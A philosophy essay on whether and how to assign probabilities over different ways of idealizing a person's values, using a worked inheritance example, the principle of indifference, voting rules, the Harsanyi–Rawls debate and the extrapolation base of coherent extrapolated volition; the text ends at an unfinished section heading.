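# Choosing a probability distribution over ways of idealizing a person's values

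## Why idealizing someone's values can call for a probability distribution

Many philosophers think that what is good for a person ultimately depends on what she wants. Because people want things out of ignorance, haste and confusion, these philosophers usually replace her current wants with what she would want after a process that corrects such faults, for example by giving her more information, more time to reflect, good advice or more coherent aims. A specified process of this kind is an *idealization procedure*, and the person as she would be at the end of it is her *ideal self*.

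There are many procedures for idealizing a person's values, and they may give different results. One response is to pick a procedure at random, or to combine the results using weights. Either way, someone has to supply a probability distribution over the procedures, which in the simplest case gives each one a nonnegative number, with the numbers adding up to 1. The difficulty is finding a basis for those numbers. Drawing lots may be a fair way to deal with the disagreement if some distribution is neutral. Otherwise, this approach only replaces an arbitrary choice of procedure with an arbitrary choice of distribution.

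### Why theorists idealize

Bernard Williams gave the best-known example. A man wants to drink from the glass in front of him, which he believes holds gin but actually holds petrol. It seems wrong to conclude that he has a reason to drink it. If he knew about the petrol, he would no longer want to, and the desire he would have then seems to be the one that counts. *Too many cooks* (Horne, 2022) gives a less drastic case. Someone longs to be a famous athlete, unaware that the training would bore her and the public scrutiny would make her miserable. She wants the life she pictures, which isn't available to her.

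In both cases, idealization removes a desire. It can also add desires, a point Horne emphasizes. A person who has never heard of kiwi fruit, but who would love it if she tried it, plausibly has some reason to try it. If idealization only removed mistakes, it would shorten the list of things worth doing, but including everything the person would come to love makes the list very long.

Incoherence is a different sort of fault. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Lisbon to one in Rome, Rome to Athens, and Athens to Lisbon. If she will pay a little for each swap she likes, a travel agent can sell her a series of swaps that leaves her with her original ticket and less money. More facts won't help, since she may already know all three cities well. She has to drop one of the three preferences. Dropping any one makes her ranking coherent, but which one she drops determines which city comes first.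 If she drops the preference for Lisbon over Rome, her ranking becomes Rome, Athens, Lisbon. Dropping Rome over Athens puts Athens first, and dropping Athens over Lisbon puts Lisbon first.

Humeans about reasons deny that any rational principle governs what a person should want, but they also reject desires that rest on misinformation. Jian (2020), in *Misinformation, subjectivism, and the rational criticizability of desire*, argues that these positions are in tension, because rejecting misinformed desires relies on a principle about which desires are feasible, and that principle is itself a rational requirement on desire. Jian thinks Humeans' own ideas of rationality and desire already contain this principle, so accepting it may require little change to their view. Still, if Jian is right, a theorist who merely corrects false beliefs, as in the petrol case, is already applying a standard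 to desires, and the more ambitious procedures apply further standards.

*Idealizing subjectivism* is the view that something is valuable for a person because she would value it after an idealization procedure. The result of the procedure makes the thing valuable for her, rather than being evidence of a value that exists whatever anyone thinks of it. If the result were only evidence, a procedure would be better the more reliably it found the right answer. But idealizing subjectivism has no separate answer to compare the result with, so when two procedures disagree, no independent fact about value can show which of them went wrong.

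The same idea appears in a proposal for the design of artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. This is *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV. To make the extrapolation concrete he imagined adding new knowledge to a mind, having the person think for a year, and then looking at her opinions after fifty years of growing up. The AI would have to estimate where all this leads. (Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete in the essay itself, and he meant CEV as a starting point that could rewrite or replace itself.)

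Yudkowsky calls unpredictability in the extrapolation *spread*. A person's volition has spread if, for example, there is a 30% chance that they will want a banana tomorrow, depending on quantum events or on facts that nobody knows or can compute. It has no spread if they will predictably want one or predictably not want one. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open. Where the extrapolation became too chaotic, he wanted it to stop and call a programmer, or shut down safely, instead of guessing. He did not propose settling such cases at random. He granted that enough spread would make CEV unworkable as a solution.

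Chance still enters at the edge of his proposal, because different reasonable starting definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard. He was mostly unconcerned about this as long as people ended up with a nice world, and he joked that he would roll thirteen six-sided dice to fix the program's random seeds. This disagreement between procedures differs from spread within one. The 30% in the banana case is a forecast of a single procedure's result. A probability assigned to the procedures themselves is a forecast only if somebody is going to pick one at random, and otherwise it needs some other justification. Leaving options open is also possible only for people who can wait.

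### Why one person has many ideal selves

The problem might never arise. Joshua Gert has suggested that subjectivists should find fewer ties among a person's options than their opponents do, because desires more plausibly have strengths on a single scale than objective values do. If he is right, adding up the strengths of a person's desires would usually give one answer.

Horne thinks idealization spoils this. The main example is an agent named Greenie, who wants health, happiness, intellectual stimulation and good relationships, and who has a very strong desire to protect the environment. She might satisfy these desires about equally well as a conservationist in Rangat, a marine biologist in Port-aux-Français, a climate scientist in New York or a green-technology banker in Brussels. She might also do so as a violent eco-terrorist, if she would find the work absorbing and her comrades good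 company. Philosophers who believe in objective values can rule out that last life by pointing to the reasons against killing people. The subjectivist has to work from Greenie's desires, which by stipulation the eco-terrorist's life would satisfy well.

Perhaps one ideal self can survey all these lives and finds them equally attractive, in which case Greenie has equally weighty reasons to become any of these people. Or perhaps no single mind can hold all the perspectives together, in which case Greenie has several ideal selves, all of whom started from the same actual person. The marine biologist and the conservationist would probably get along, but the conservationist would be horrified by the terrorist's violence, and the terrorist would despise the conservationist's comfortable life and small contribution.

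So far, the ideal selves all keep every one of Greenie's present desires and differ only in how well they satisfy each one. Horne doubts that a theorist can require ideal selves to keep every desire. If satisfying one desire much better can make up for satisfying another slightly worse, it is hard to see why a larger gain could not make up for losing a desire altogether. Suppose Greenie also wants to help the working poor in her home town and care for her elderly parents. She can hardly fit everything into one life, and each way of giving something up produces another candidate for her ideal self.

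Coherence can't break the tie because, as the three holidays show, several rankings can be perfectly coherent and still disagree. Horne argues that elegance or simplicity, which scientists use to choose between theories that fit the data equally well, can't break it either. If elegance is a value that holds whatever the person cares about, a subjectivist isn't entitled to use it to overrule her. If it is part of what it means to be idealized, every ideal self already has it in full, so it can't help us choose between them.

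The second half of this dilemma looks less secure than the first. A subjectivist could say that elegance comes in degrees and that the most elegant self is the right one. Horne accepts that theorists could rank selves this way, but asks why we should expect a single one at the top. That question seems fair, and it gets harder to answer with every standard a theorist adds. If one self is more elegant and another more coherent, someone has to decide how to weigh elegance against coherence, and idealizing subjectivism doesn't provide the weights.

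Closeness to the actual self may not single out one ideal self, though it is the most tempting tie-breaker because it seems to respect the person deliberating. Closeness could be measured by how many of her values survive, how many other values follow from them, how strong they are, or how long she has held them, and these measures may favor different ideal selves. In the holiday case, counting the surviving values doesn't break the tie, because each repaired ranking keeps two of the three original preferences. Horne also objects to the tie-breaker in principle. Theorists idealize because the actual self's attitudes are often mistaken, so it is odd to favor the ideal self that changes them least. The closest ideal self is also no more truly the person than the others are, since each of them is her with full information and without errors of reasoning.

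These arguments show that uniqueness needs a defence, but they don't show that ideal selves in fact diverge. Nobody has fully idealized a person, and Greenie's several selves are stipulated. Most careful procedures might bring most people to much the same values, in which case the probabilities would hardly matter. Yudkowsky left that possibility open for his starting definitions too. But someone who holds that the procedure makes things valuable can't simply assume agreement, and the holiday example shows that agreement can fail even in a very small case.

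Horne considers giving each ideal self one vote, but prefers to let the actual self choose which ideal self to follow. Another option is a lottery, which Horne would not welcome. Horne thinks tossing a coin is sensible when choosing between boxes of cereal, but seems too casual when choosing between lives. I think this objection has some force. But if no reason favours one ideal self over the rest, a person who draws lots at least does not claim to have found such a reason.

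### Ana's estate

We can put numbers on this with a small example, using an invented person and invented numbers. Ana is eighty and has to leave her estate either to her family (F) or to strangers in need (S). We assume at first that all of it goes to one or the other. She is undecided, and she wants to do what she would want after thinking about it properly. She cannot postpone the decision forever, because if she dies without a will, the law will determine who inherits.

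What would count as thinking about it properly? At least three conditions could vary, and a theorist could randomize any of them.

First, the order of reflection can matter. Ana will reread forty years of letters from her family, work through the arguments for giving strangers' interests the same weight as relatives', and spend a month among the people the money would help. She ends with the same information whatever the order, but what she encounters first affects how she interprets the rest. If she starts with the letters, she reads the arguments as a demand to abandon people who relied on her. If she starts with either of the others, she reads the letters as the record of a family that has already had plenty.

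Then there is the choice of advisor. Ana talks the matter over at length with one person, who may be her sister, an economist or a philosopher. Finally, some conditions vary by degree, and the length of her reflection is one of them. Let it run anywhere from 1 year to 100. (Like the fifty years in Yudkowsky's essay, these years are imaginary. What matters is what Ana would conclude, and she need not live to conclude it.)

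Her verdicts are as follows. Each row is a separate version of the case, with one condition open and the other two fixed.

| Open condition | Options | Ana ends at F | Ana ends at S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of reflection | 6 orders of letters, arguments and visit | the 2 orders that start with the letters | the other 4 orders |
| Advisor | sister, economist, philosopher | sister | economist, philosopher |
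| Length of reflection | any length from 1 to 100 years | less than 10 years | 10 years or more |

### Equal chances, and equal chances for what

If nothing favours one of Ana's options over another, the obvious move is to give them all the same chance. The mathematician James Bernoulli introduced a rule to this effect, and later writers knew it as the principle of non-sufficient reason. Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, found that name clumsy and called it the *principle of indifference*. In his statement, if there is no known reason for asserting one of several alternatives rather than another, then relative to that knowledge each has an equal probability. Equal probabilities are compulsory "if there is an absence of positive ground for assigning unequal ones". (Odegard (2010), in *Ignorance and Equiprobability*, points out that Keynes uses the one name for three different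 principles. This is the first of them, and it is Bernoulli's.)

A *measure* is a rule that gives every set of options a size. On a six-sided die, the simplest measure counts faces, so the set of even numbers has size 3. Dividing every size by 6 gives the whole set a size of 1 and turns the measure into a probability distribution, in which an even number has probability 1/2. A *partition* divides the options into groups that do not overlap and leave nothing out. The six single faces form a partition, as do the two groups "six" and "not six", and the three groups "1 or 2", "3 or 4" and "5 or 6".

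The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to every member of a partition, but it doesn't determine which partition to use. For a die roll, it gives a six a probability of 1/6 if the partition is the six faces, but 1/2 if the partition is "six" and "not six".

Nobody hesitates between these numbers with a real die. The philosopher of science John Norton explains why in *Problems for Probability*. A good die is a perfect cube that someone rolls vigorously, and these physical facts give each face the same chance. The principle of indifference assigns equal probabilities whenever there is no reason to favour one outcome, even where no such mechanism exists. Keynes himself warned that the rule, as it stands, can lead to contradictions. Someone who has never seen a book's cover has no reason to prefer red to not-red, so the principle gives red a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning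 gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue, so the three probabilities add up to 3/2, but the total for all colours cannot exceed 1.

In Ana's case the arithmetic is just as easy to push around. Equal chances for the six orders give F a probability of 2/6, or 1/3. Equal chances for the three advisors also give F 1/3. But someone might sort the advisors into relatives and outsiders and give those two groups equal chances, which raises F to 1/2 without any change in Ana, her advisors or what they would tell her. For the length of reflection there is no finite list to count at all, and one needs some other way of saying how much of the range lies below ten years. (Joseph Bertrand's paradox about a random chord of a circle, which has three defensible answers, is the classic warning about such cases.)

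Keynes saw a second problem, which does not depend on partitions. People who apply the principle always know of some differences between the alternatives, and they have to judge that these differences are irrelevant. Someone who draws balls from an urn by hand treats their colour as irrelevant to which one comes out. But if the black balls are iron and the white ones tin, and she uses a magnet, the difference matters a great deal. Saying that there is "no known reason" therefore depends on a judgment about what would count as a reason. Keynes concluded that the lack of a ground for telling alternatives apart is necessary for them to be equally probable but not, it seems, sufficient.

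This matters for Ana because so much is known about her options. Her sister has known her all her life and is fond of the heirs. The economist has never met the heirs but understands much better what the money would do elsewhere. Giving these two the same probability may be reasonable, but it would reflect a judgment that none of this counts for or against either of them as a guide to Ana's values, rather than a lack of information.

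Norton splits Keynes's statement into two parts. The first is that a person with no reason to prefer one possibility should not prefer it, and the second is that she should express this by assigning equal probabilities. He accepts the first and blames the paradoxes on the second. By the first part, Ana should not favour the economist without a reason, but this does not imply that she should assign probabilities of 1/3. Anyone who draws lots needs a number, however, because every lottery gives each ticket some probability.

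Anyone who wants to settle Ana's will by drawing an ideal self therefore has four choices to make, and each depends on those before it. The first is what the probabilities mean. The 1/3 for F could be the chance in an actual draw, a degree of belief about what she would conclude, or a share of influence over the result, and a number that is sensible on one reading may not be on another. The second is which orders, advisors or lengths of reflection are eligible, and when two descriptions count as the same option. The third is how to weight the options, equally or otherwise. The fourth is how to test the result, for instance by checking whether Ana's money would go to different people under another set of weights that looked just as reasonable.

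## What the probabilities stand for

Suppose Ana gives each of her three possible advisors, one of whom is her sister, a probability of 1/3. The number could be a *degree of belief*, meaning she is one-third confident that her sister is the right person to consult. It could be a *chance*, meaning she will roll a die and consult her sister if it lands on 1 or 2. Or it could be a *weight*, meaning she will work out where all three conversations would lead and count the one with her sister for a third of the result.

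These numbers need different kinds of support. A degree of belief should rest on evidence, such as a history of good advice. Ana can easily verify a chance by checking that the die is fair, but she still has to defend giving the advisors those chances. The usual defence is that the advisors have equal claims, which can also support equal weights. Weights can instead depend on how much of what Ana cares about now each advisor represents. If the sister represents more of it than the others do, perhaps she should count for more than a third.

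Someone can accept one of these numbers and reject the others. For example, a father can consistently be 80% sure that his daughter would enjoy the last slice of cake more than his son would, and still toss a coin to decide who gets it.

### Is there a right procedure to have beliefs about?

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) responds to David Enoch's argument that subjectivists can't justify idealizing a person's desires in the way we justify repairing a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to replace her watch's battery and have the mechanism cleaned, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a watch with a dying battery would also be right, and this reason for repairing it would disappear.

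Idealization is *truth-tracking* if its purpose is to find out what is valuable, as we use a watch to find out the time. Idealizing subjectivists believe it is instead *constitutive*, meaning that its result makes things valuable. Only a truth-tracking procedure can have a record of getting things right.

Suppose there is an independent fact about where Ana's money ought to go, and exactly one of her advisors is a good guide to such facts. The good guide is right nine times in ten, and each of the others is right half the time. Ana starts by giving each advisor a 1/3 probability of being the good guide. Then she remembers an earlier decision where her sister turned out to be right and the other two wrong. If her sister is the good guide, the probability of that pattern is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.225. If the economist is, it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.025, and the same goes for the philosopher.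 Because Ana began with equal probabilities, she can apply Bayes's rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence) by dividing each number by their total, 0.275. Her sister's probability rises to about 0.82, and the other two fall to about 0.09 each.

Ana also seems to have no reason to draw lots if the probabilities are beliefs. Say she is 1/3 confident that the money ought to go to her family (F) and 2/3 confident that it ought to go to strangers (S), and either mistake would be equally bad. If she leaves everything to S, she has a 2/3 probability of being right. If she holds a draw that gives F a chance of *q*, her probability of being right is *q* × 1/3 + (1 − *q*) × 2/3 = 2/3 − *q*/3. Any chance she gives to F therefore makes a mistake more likely. A draw that matches her beliefs, with *q* equal to 1/3, lowers her probability of being right to 5/9. So a person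 who thinks that idealization tracks an independent truth should estimate which procedure is most reliable, form her best view of the answer, and follow it. She may want a probability distribution, but she has no reason to use a lottery unless the options are exactly tied.

Sobel defends subjectivism against Enoch by arguing that the point of idealizing is to give a person an accurate idea of what her options would be like, so that her desires respond to the options themselves. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that leftover toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. These precautions don't assume that any flavour is best regardless of what she thinks of it. Enoch maintains in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that the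 problem remains.

If Sobel is right, a subjectivist can still use evidence to decide how much weight some procedures deserve. An advisor who gave Ana false information about what strangers would do with the money would deserve less weight, or none. But this only separates accurate procedures from inaccurate ones. Ana's six orders of reflection all leave her with the same information, and two honest advisors could describe her options equally well and still lead her to different wills. In such cases, a subjectivist has no further facts about the options to use in ranking the procedures.

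### Nothing to be ignorant of

This causes trouble for the principle of indifference, which, according to Shackel's *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, is supposed to express a truth about possibilities of which we are equally ignorant. Ana's table of verdicts is complete, so she knows where each conversation would lead. If all three conversations are equally good ways of idealizing her, and idealization is constitutive, there is no further fact about which advisor was right. Someone who assigns 1/6 to each face of a die can check the result after the roll, but in this case Ana could find nothing later that showed the economist had been right.

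A subjectivist can still be uncertain about other things. In a realistic case, Ana wouldn't know where each advisor would lead her, and she could have degrees of belief about that. She might also think that one procedure makes things valuable for her, without knowing which. She could then divide her confidence among the candidates, but only philosophical argument could change it, since no procedure would have a track record. Or she might be unsure whether value is independent of her attitudes. In these cases there are possibilities for the principle of indifference to apply to, whatever its other faults.

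The principle of indifference doesn't apply if Ana knows all the verdicts and has concluded that several procedures have equal standing, because there is no unknown truth for her to assign probabilities to. Arguments that equal degrees of belief are the most accurate run into the same difficulty, since a degree of belief can be accurate only if there is a truth for it to be close to. Ana can still choose to give the procedures equal chances or equal weights, but that is a decision about how to treat them, and she can't defend it by pointing out how little she knows.

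### Equal claims and the democratic solution

A better defence is Horne's point that no ideal self is more truly the person than the others, so they all have an equal claim on her. This argument would hold even if Ana knew everything about her ideal selves, but it depends on how she counts them. If two orders of reflection lead to the same ideal self, for instance, it isn't obvious whether that self has one claim or two.

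Horne considers a *democratic solution* based on equal claims. Each ideal self votes on what the actual person should do, and the person should do whatever wins. The simplest rule is plurality, which picks the option with the most first-place votes, but it can pick badly. Suppose Ana could also leave everything to the town hospital (H), and that she has ten ideal selves. Four rank the options F, S, H, three rank them S, H, F, and three rank them H, S, F. The family wins with four first-place votes, although the other six selves would rather leave the money to either the strangers or the hospital than to the family.

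A ranking system uses more of this information. In a Borda count with three options, each self gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her third. The strangers now win with 13 points, against 9 for the hospital and 8 for the family. Horne suspects such systems would usually favour moderate options, because the more radical selves would get little support from the rest. Greenie's eco-terrorist self would probably lose to the marine biologist.

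Voting doesn't always pick a winner, though. The traveller with circular preferences could repair them in three ways, which gave the rankings Rome, Athens, Lisbon; Athens, Lisbon, Rome; and Lisbon, Rome, Athens. If each of these coherent selves gets one vote, Lisbon beats Rome, Rome beats Athens, and Athens beats Lisbon, each by two votes to one. The majority therefore has the same circular preferences that she idealized to get rid of. This is Condorcet's paradox, in which a group of people with consistent rankings has inconsistent majority preferences. A Borda count doesn't help, since every city gets three points. Any rule that treats the three selves alike and the three cities alike must produce a tie.

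Horne knows about Condorcet's paradox and is fairly confident that social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual rankings into a collective decision, can deal with the technical problems. The holiday case suggests that it will sometimes need a tie-breaker from outside the vote, and a lottery is an obvious candidate.

Horne's main objection is that the democratic solution can leave people unaware of their own reasons or unmoved by them. Nobody can identify a huge number of ideal selves and add up their rankings, so most people would never know what they ought to do. Even a person who learned the result might not care about it, and this wouldn't make her irrational. That person's ideal selves may have voted for the same action for contradictory reasons, leaving her no single set of reasons to adopt. Many people become subjectivists because they want a person's reasons to be able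 to move her. Horne doesn't consider the objection decisive, but prefers a theory that avoids it.

A lottery requires less work than a vote, because a person has to work out the views of only the ideal self she draws, rather than idealize herself in every eligible way before counting the votes. That self also has a coherent set of reasons for what she recommends. But the actual person may still wonder why she should listen to this self when another was just as likely to be drawn, and the only answer is that the procedure was fair.

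### Harsanyi and Rawls on being anyone

Moral philosophers have had a similar argument about fairness between people. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed that just principles for a society are those its members would agree to in an *original position*. A "veil of ignorance" keeps the parties from knowing their own characteristics or conceptions of the good, so nobody can tailor the principles to suit herself (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Original Position*).

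The economist John Harsanyi used the same idea in the 1950s, before Rawls. In his version, the chooser supposes that she has an equal chance of being anyone in the society. If there are *n* people, with levels of well-being *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, her expected well-being is (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*, which is the average. A rational chooser would therefore pick the society with the highest average well-being. Rawls refused to let the parties use such probabilities. He argued that they should judge each society by the position of its worst-off members, and called this the *difference principle*. It applies the *maximin* rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is best.

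Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argues that maximin is irrational. In his example, a New Yorker has two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires flying there. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so under maximin she must turn it down, however unlikely a crash is and however much she wants the job. Harsanyi thinks the difference principle has similar faults. If a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other with terminal cancer, then under the difference principle the doctor must give it to the cancer patient, who will live only a few months longer. Harsanyi would give it to the other patient, who would return to health.

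These examples count against maximin as a general rule, but they don't show that the parties should assume equal probabilities. The traveller has good evidence that crashes are rare, while Rawls's parties have no comparable evidence about who they are. Maximin and the principle of indifference are also only two of the four rules that *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists for decisions in which no probabilities are available. However, the parties lack evidence because Rawls stipulated what they know. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, doubts that a Rawlsian can answer Harsanyi just by making the veil thicker, because the Rawlsian would then have to justify preferring the thicker veil.

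Daskal thinks the real disagreement is over an assumption called *continuity*. Suppose someone prefers an excellent result to a decent one, and a decent one to a terrible one. If her preferences are continuous, she will give up the decent result for a gamble on the excellent one, as long as the chance of the terrible one is small enough. Harsanyi's flight example relies on this assumption. Daskal thinks Rawlsians would do best to reject it, but argues that even this wouldn't be enough to defend the difference principle.

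Other philosophers treat the probabilities as part of a moral ideal. In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) takes Harsanyi's equal chances to express an ideal of impersonality, and Rawls's refusal to use probabilities to express autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality. Lara Buchak gives the parties equal probabilities but has them choose a rule with extra concern for the badly off. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman makes the related objection that the ideals behind Rawls's question are incompatible with giving the parties the information her equal probabilities require. The moral reading of the probabilities seems to me the most useful lesson for Ana. Nobody will actually become a random member of society, and Harsanyi's 1/*n* is a way of counting everyone's interests equally. If Ana gives her ideal selves equal probabilities for that reason, she is taking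 a moral position about them and should defend it as one.

That position doesn't determine Ana's will, because she still needs a rule for using the probabilities. Let *x* be the share of the estate that goes to her family. Suppose the ideal self she would reach with her sister's help is satisfied to degree *x*, and the other two to degree 1 − *x*. With equal probabilities, the expected satisfaction is (*x* + 2(1 − *x*))/3, or (2 − *x*)/3. It is highest when *x* is 0, so under Harsanyi's method she leaves everything to the strangers. Under maximin she splits the estate in half, because any other split leaves at least one ideal self less than half satisfied. She would still split it in half under maximin if she had fifty advisors who favoured the strangers and one who favoured her family.

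Neither method transfers perfectly from people to ideal selves. Rawls worries about the worst-off because someone has to live that life, but nobody has to live as the ideal self whose advice Ana ignores. Harsanyi acknowledges that his approach requires at least rough comparisons of how much different people would benefit. Ideal selves with very different values may be even harder to compare. The calculation above assumed a common scale.

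### Drawing, voting and averaging

Ana might instead skip satisfaction and combine the verdicts directly. Suppose her estate is worth $300,000, and verdict F has weight 1/3 and verdict S has weight 2/3. If she draws lots with those chances, her family has a one-in-three chance of getting everything. In a weighted majority vote, the strangers get everything. If she averages the verdicts, her family gets $100,000 and the strangers get $200,000.

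These methods respond very differently when the weights change:

| Weight on F | Draw: chance that the family gets everything | Majority vote: who gets everything | Average: amount for the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 33.3% | strangers | $100,000 |
| 0.34 | 34% | strangers | $102,000 |
| 0.49 | 49% | strangers | $147,000 |
| 0.51 | 51% | family | $153,000 |

With an average, every change in the weights moves some money. Raising the weight on F from 1/3 to 0.34 gives the family another $2,000. With a draw, the same change raises the family's chance of inheriting but will probably make no difference to who inherits. Ana could hold the draw by picking a random number between 0 and 1 and leaving everything to her family if it is below the weight on F. The change then affects who inherits only if the number falls between 1/3 and 0.34, which has a probability of less than 1%.

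With a majority vote between two options, a change in the weights has no effect at all until one of them crosses one half, and then it moves the whole $300,000. This makes the vote attractive when everyone agrees that the weight on F is well below a half but nobody can agree on the exact figure. It is much less attractive near the threshold, where a difference of two percentage points, which nobody could justify with any confidence, decides everything. (With three or more options, a plurality winner can change without any weight crossing one half.)

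A vote can also shut out a minority view every time. If Ana faced thirty such decisions with the same weights, the view that favours her family would lose all thirty votes, but it would win about ten draws. With only one will, though, the family gets nothing if they lose the draw. Averaging would always give them something, but it only works when the thing at stake can be divided. Greenie can't be one-third banker and two-thirds marine biologist in any useful sense, and half a course of antibiotics might cure neither of Harsanyi's patients. Averaging can also produce an outcome that nobody recommends, such as splitting Ana's estate when each of her ideal selves wants to leave all of it to one side or the other.

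Averaging the verdicts also differs from maximizing average satisfaction, which, with the same weights, gave everything to the strangers. The two methods agree only under some assumptions. For example, if each self's satisfaction grows logarithmically with the share that goes where she wants, both methods give the family 1/3.

Whichever method Ana uses, the weights depend on how she describes her advisors. If she goes back to sorting them into relatives and outsiders, the draw becomes a coin toss, the family's share under the average rises to $150,000, and the vote ends in a tie.

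## Which options count, and what counts as one option

So far Ana has had three advisors, and the trouble came from grouping them in different ways. But we have not explained why those three are candidates while her neighbours, her doctor and several million strangers are not. The *eligible set* contains the advisors, orders or selves that a lottery can pick. Ana has to decide what belongs in this set before she can give its members equal chances, and she also has to decide when two members count as one.

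### Where the eligible set ends

Insurers face a similar difficulty. Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely Ana, who is eighty, is to reach ninety. It could look up what share of eighty-year-old women do. But Ana is also a former smoker, a daily swimmer and the child of long-lived parents, and each of these groups has a different survival rate. John Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century that any individual belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Hans Reichenbach, who identified probabilities with long-run frequencies, called choosing among them the problem of the reference class. He advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

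Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that people who reject Reichenbach's account of probability also face the reference class problem. The principle of indifference, for example, yields a probability only after someone has specified the possibilities. Hájek responds by treating conditional probabilities as basic. Ana then has one probability of reaching ninety given that she is an eighty-year-old woman and another given that she swims every day, and there need not be an unconditional probability as well.

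Suppose Ana decides to draw her advisor at random from a large group of people. With invented numbers, the choice of group might matter this much:

| Group Ana draws from | Members who would lead her to F |
|---|---|
| living adults | 70% |
| moral philosophers | 25% |
| her own possible selves, ten years from now | 50% |

Reichenbach's advice makes sense for the insurer, because a narrower class usually gives a better forecast and the company can check its forecasts against actual deaths. Ana isn't forecasting anything, and if she keeps narrowing the class to people more like her, she ends up alone in it, still undecided. Hájek's conditional probabilities are clear in her case (70% given one group, 25% given another), but she can hold only one draw, so she still has to pick a group.

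Some arguments don't need an exact boundary. In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) argues that people should be less sure of their moral views because so many others disagree. He says that whichever population someone takes as the reference class of competent moral judges, only a tiny fraction of it will share her complete set of moral beliefs. That is plausible for both adults in general and philosophers, so he doesn't need to specify the class. Ana could do the same if every reasonable group gave F about the same share, but the groups in the table give it quite different shares.

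She might look for a reason to prefer one group. Drawing from all living adults avoids any claim about expertise, but it is odd for an idealizing subjectivist, who thinks a random stranger's only role is to help Ana see her options clearly. Moral philosophers have more practice with the arguments about relatives and strangers. But they also chose a career in abstract argument, so someone who doubts that abstract argument improves a person's values will doubt that they are the right group.

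Ana's possible future selves have a better claim, since each of them is Ana. But they include Ana after a stroke and Ana after a year with a swindler. She would want to exclude these, but to do so she needs a view about which changes improve a person's judgment, and that view is a theory of idealization, which she had hoped to avoid choosing.

After excluding the bad cases, Ana still has to weight the remaining selves, and if she weights them by likelihood, the result depends on her circumstances. Suppose she would come to favour F if she moved in with her daughter and S if she stayed in her flat, and that each is equally likely. F then gets 50%. If her daughter redecorates the spare room and the chance that Ana moves rises to 80%, F's share also rises to 80%, although neither future self has changed her mind. The redecoration is relevant to predicting what Ana will come to favour, but it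 is much less clear that it should affect what she ideally values.

### Whose volitions CEV starts from

Coherent extrapolated volition raises the boundary question for everybody at once. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to start from humankind in general instead of from the programmers or some other group, partly so that people living now would have no motive to fight over the starting point.

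In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom calls the individuals whose volitions the AI extrapolates the *extrapolation base*, and he observes that the answer "everybody" does not settle whether to include fetuses, people with severe dementia, the dead, people who have yet to be born, animals and digital minds. He also raises the problem of what counts as one option by asking whether each hemisphere of a split-brain patient should get its own weight, and whether that weight should equal the weight of an ordinary person's whole brain.

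Bostrom describes one approach that starts with the adults alive when the AI is created and uses an initial extrapolation to determine whether to widen the base. He suggests that the exact boundary might make little difference, because relatively few individuals are borderline. This seems right for fetuses, but not for some other groups. About eight billion people are alive today, and demographers estimate that more than a hundred billion have ever been born. If the dead had equal weight, the living would have less than a tenth of the total.

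If the first group decides on the boundary, the result still depends on which group was chosen to go first. Suppose a base of ten people votes six to four against including five animals, so the animals stay out. Had the animals been in from the start, and had their extrapolated volitions favoured staying in, the base would have voted nine to six to keep them. Each base approves of its own boundary, so that approval gives no reason to prefer one base to the other.

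Yudkowsky later defended starting with living humans by suggesting that people who care about animals could use some of their own share of influence on animals' behalf. This protects animals to the extent that humans care about them, so it will not satisfy someone who thinks animals have claims of their own. But if the aim is a starting point that most people can accept without a fight, "every living human" has the advantage of being simple and hard to mistake for a trick. This justifies the boundary as a settlement between parties, which need not match who has the best claim to be included.

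### Five advisors, three of them alike

Suppose Ana has settled on five people. Three are pupils of the same teacher, and all three would lead her to F. The other two have never met the teacher or each other, and both would lead her to S. If each person gets an equal chance, F has a probability of 3/5. If each school of thought gets an equal chance, F has a probability of 1/3, because the three pupils count as one school and the other two people count as one each. Averaging would give the family $180,000 of the $300,000 estate in the first case and $100,000 in the second. A majority vote would give the family the whole estate in the first case and nothing in the second.

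Counting by person is also easy to exploit. If someone adds five more of the teacher's pupils to the list, and they would all say the same thing, F's share rises from 60% to 80%.

How Ana should count depends on what she wants the probabilities to stand for. Suppose first that they stand for degrees of belief, that there is an independent fact about where the money should go, that Ana starts out evenly divided, and that anyone who thinks the matter through has a 70% chance of being right. If all five advisors did their own thinking, two of the three reports for F cancel the two for S, and the remaining report leaves her 70% confident in F. But if the pupils are only repeating their teacher, the three reports for F count as one. That one cancels one of the two for S, so she should be 30% confident in F, which supports the opposite will.

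This reasoning works only if there is a fact for the advisors to be right about. If idealization is constitutive, Ana has to consider who has a claim on her instead. The advisors have no such claim, and if anyone does, it is her ideal selves, so she should count the ideal selves that the pupils would lead her to.

That number could be one or three. If all three conversations would leave her with exactly the same outlook, there seems to be one self that she can reach by three routes. But one pupil might leave her moved by gratitude, another by an old promise to her husband, and the last by a suspicion that charities waste money. These would be three outlooks that happen to agree about the will. Most real cases would lie in between. Two versions of Ana could share every major commitment but differ over how much to leave the cleaner, and the idea of an equal claim doesn't determine whether that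 difference makes them two claimants.

### Counting consistent sets of values

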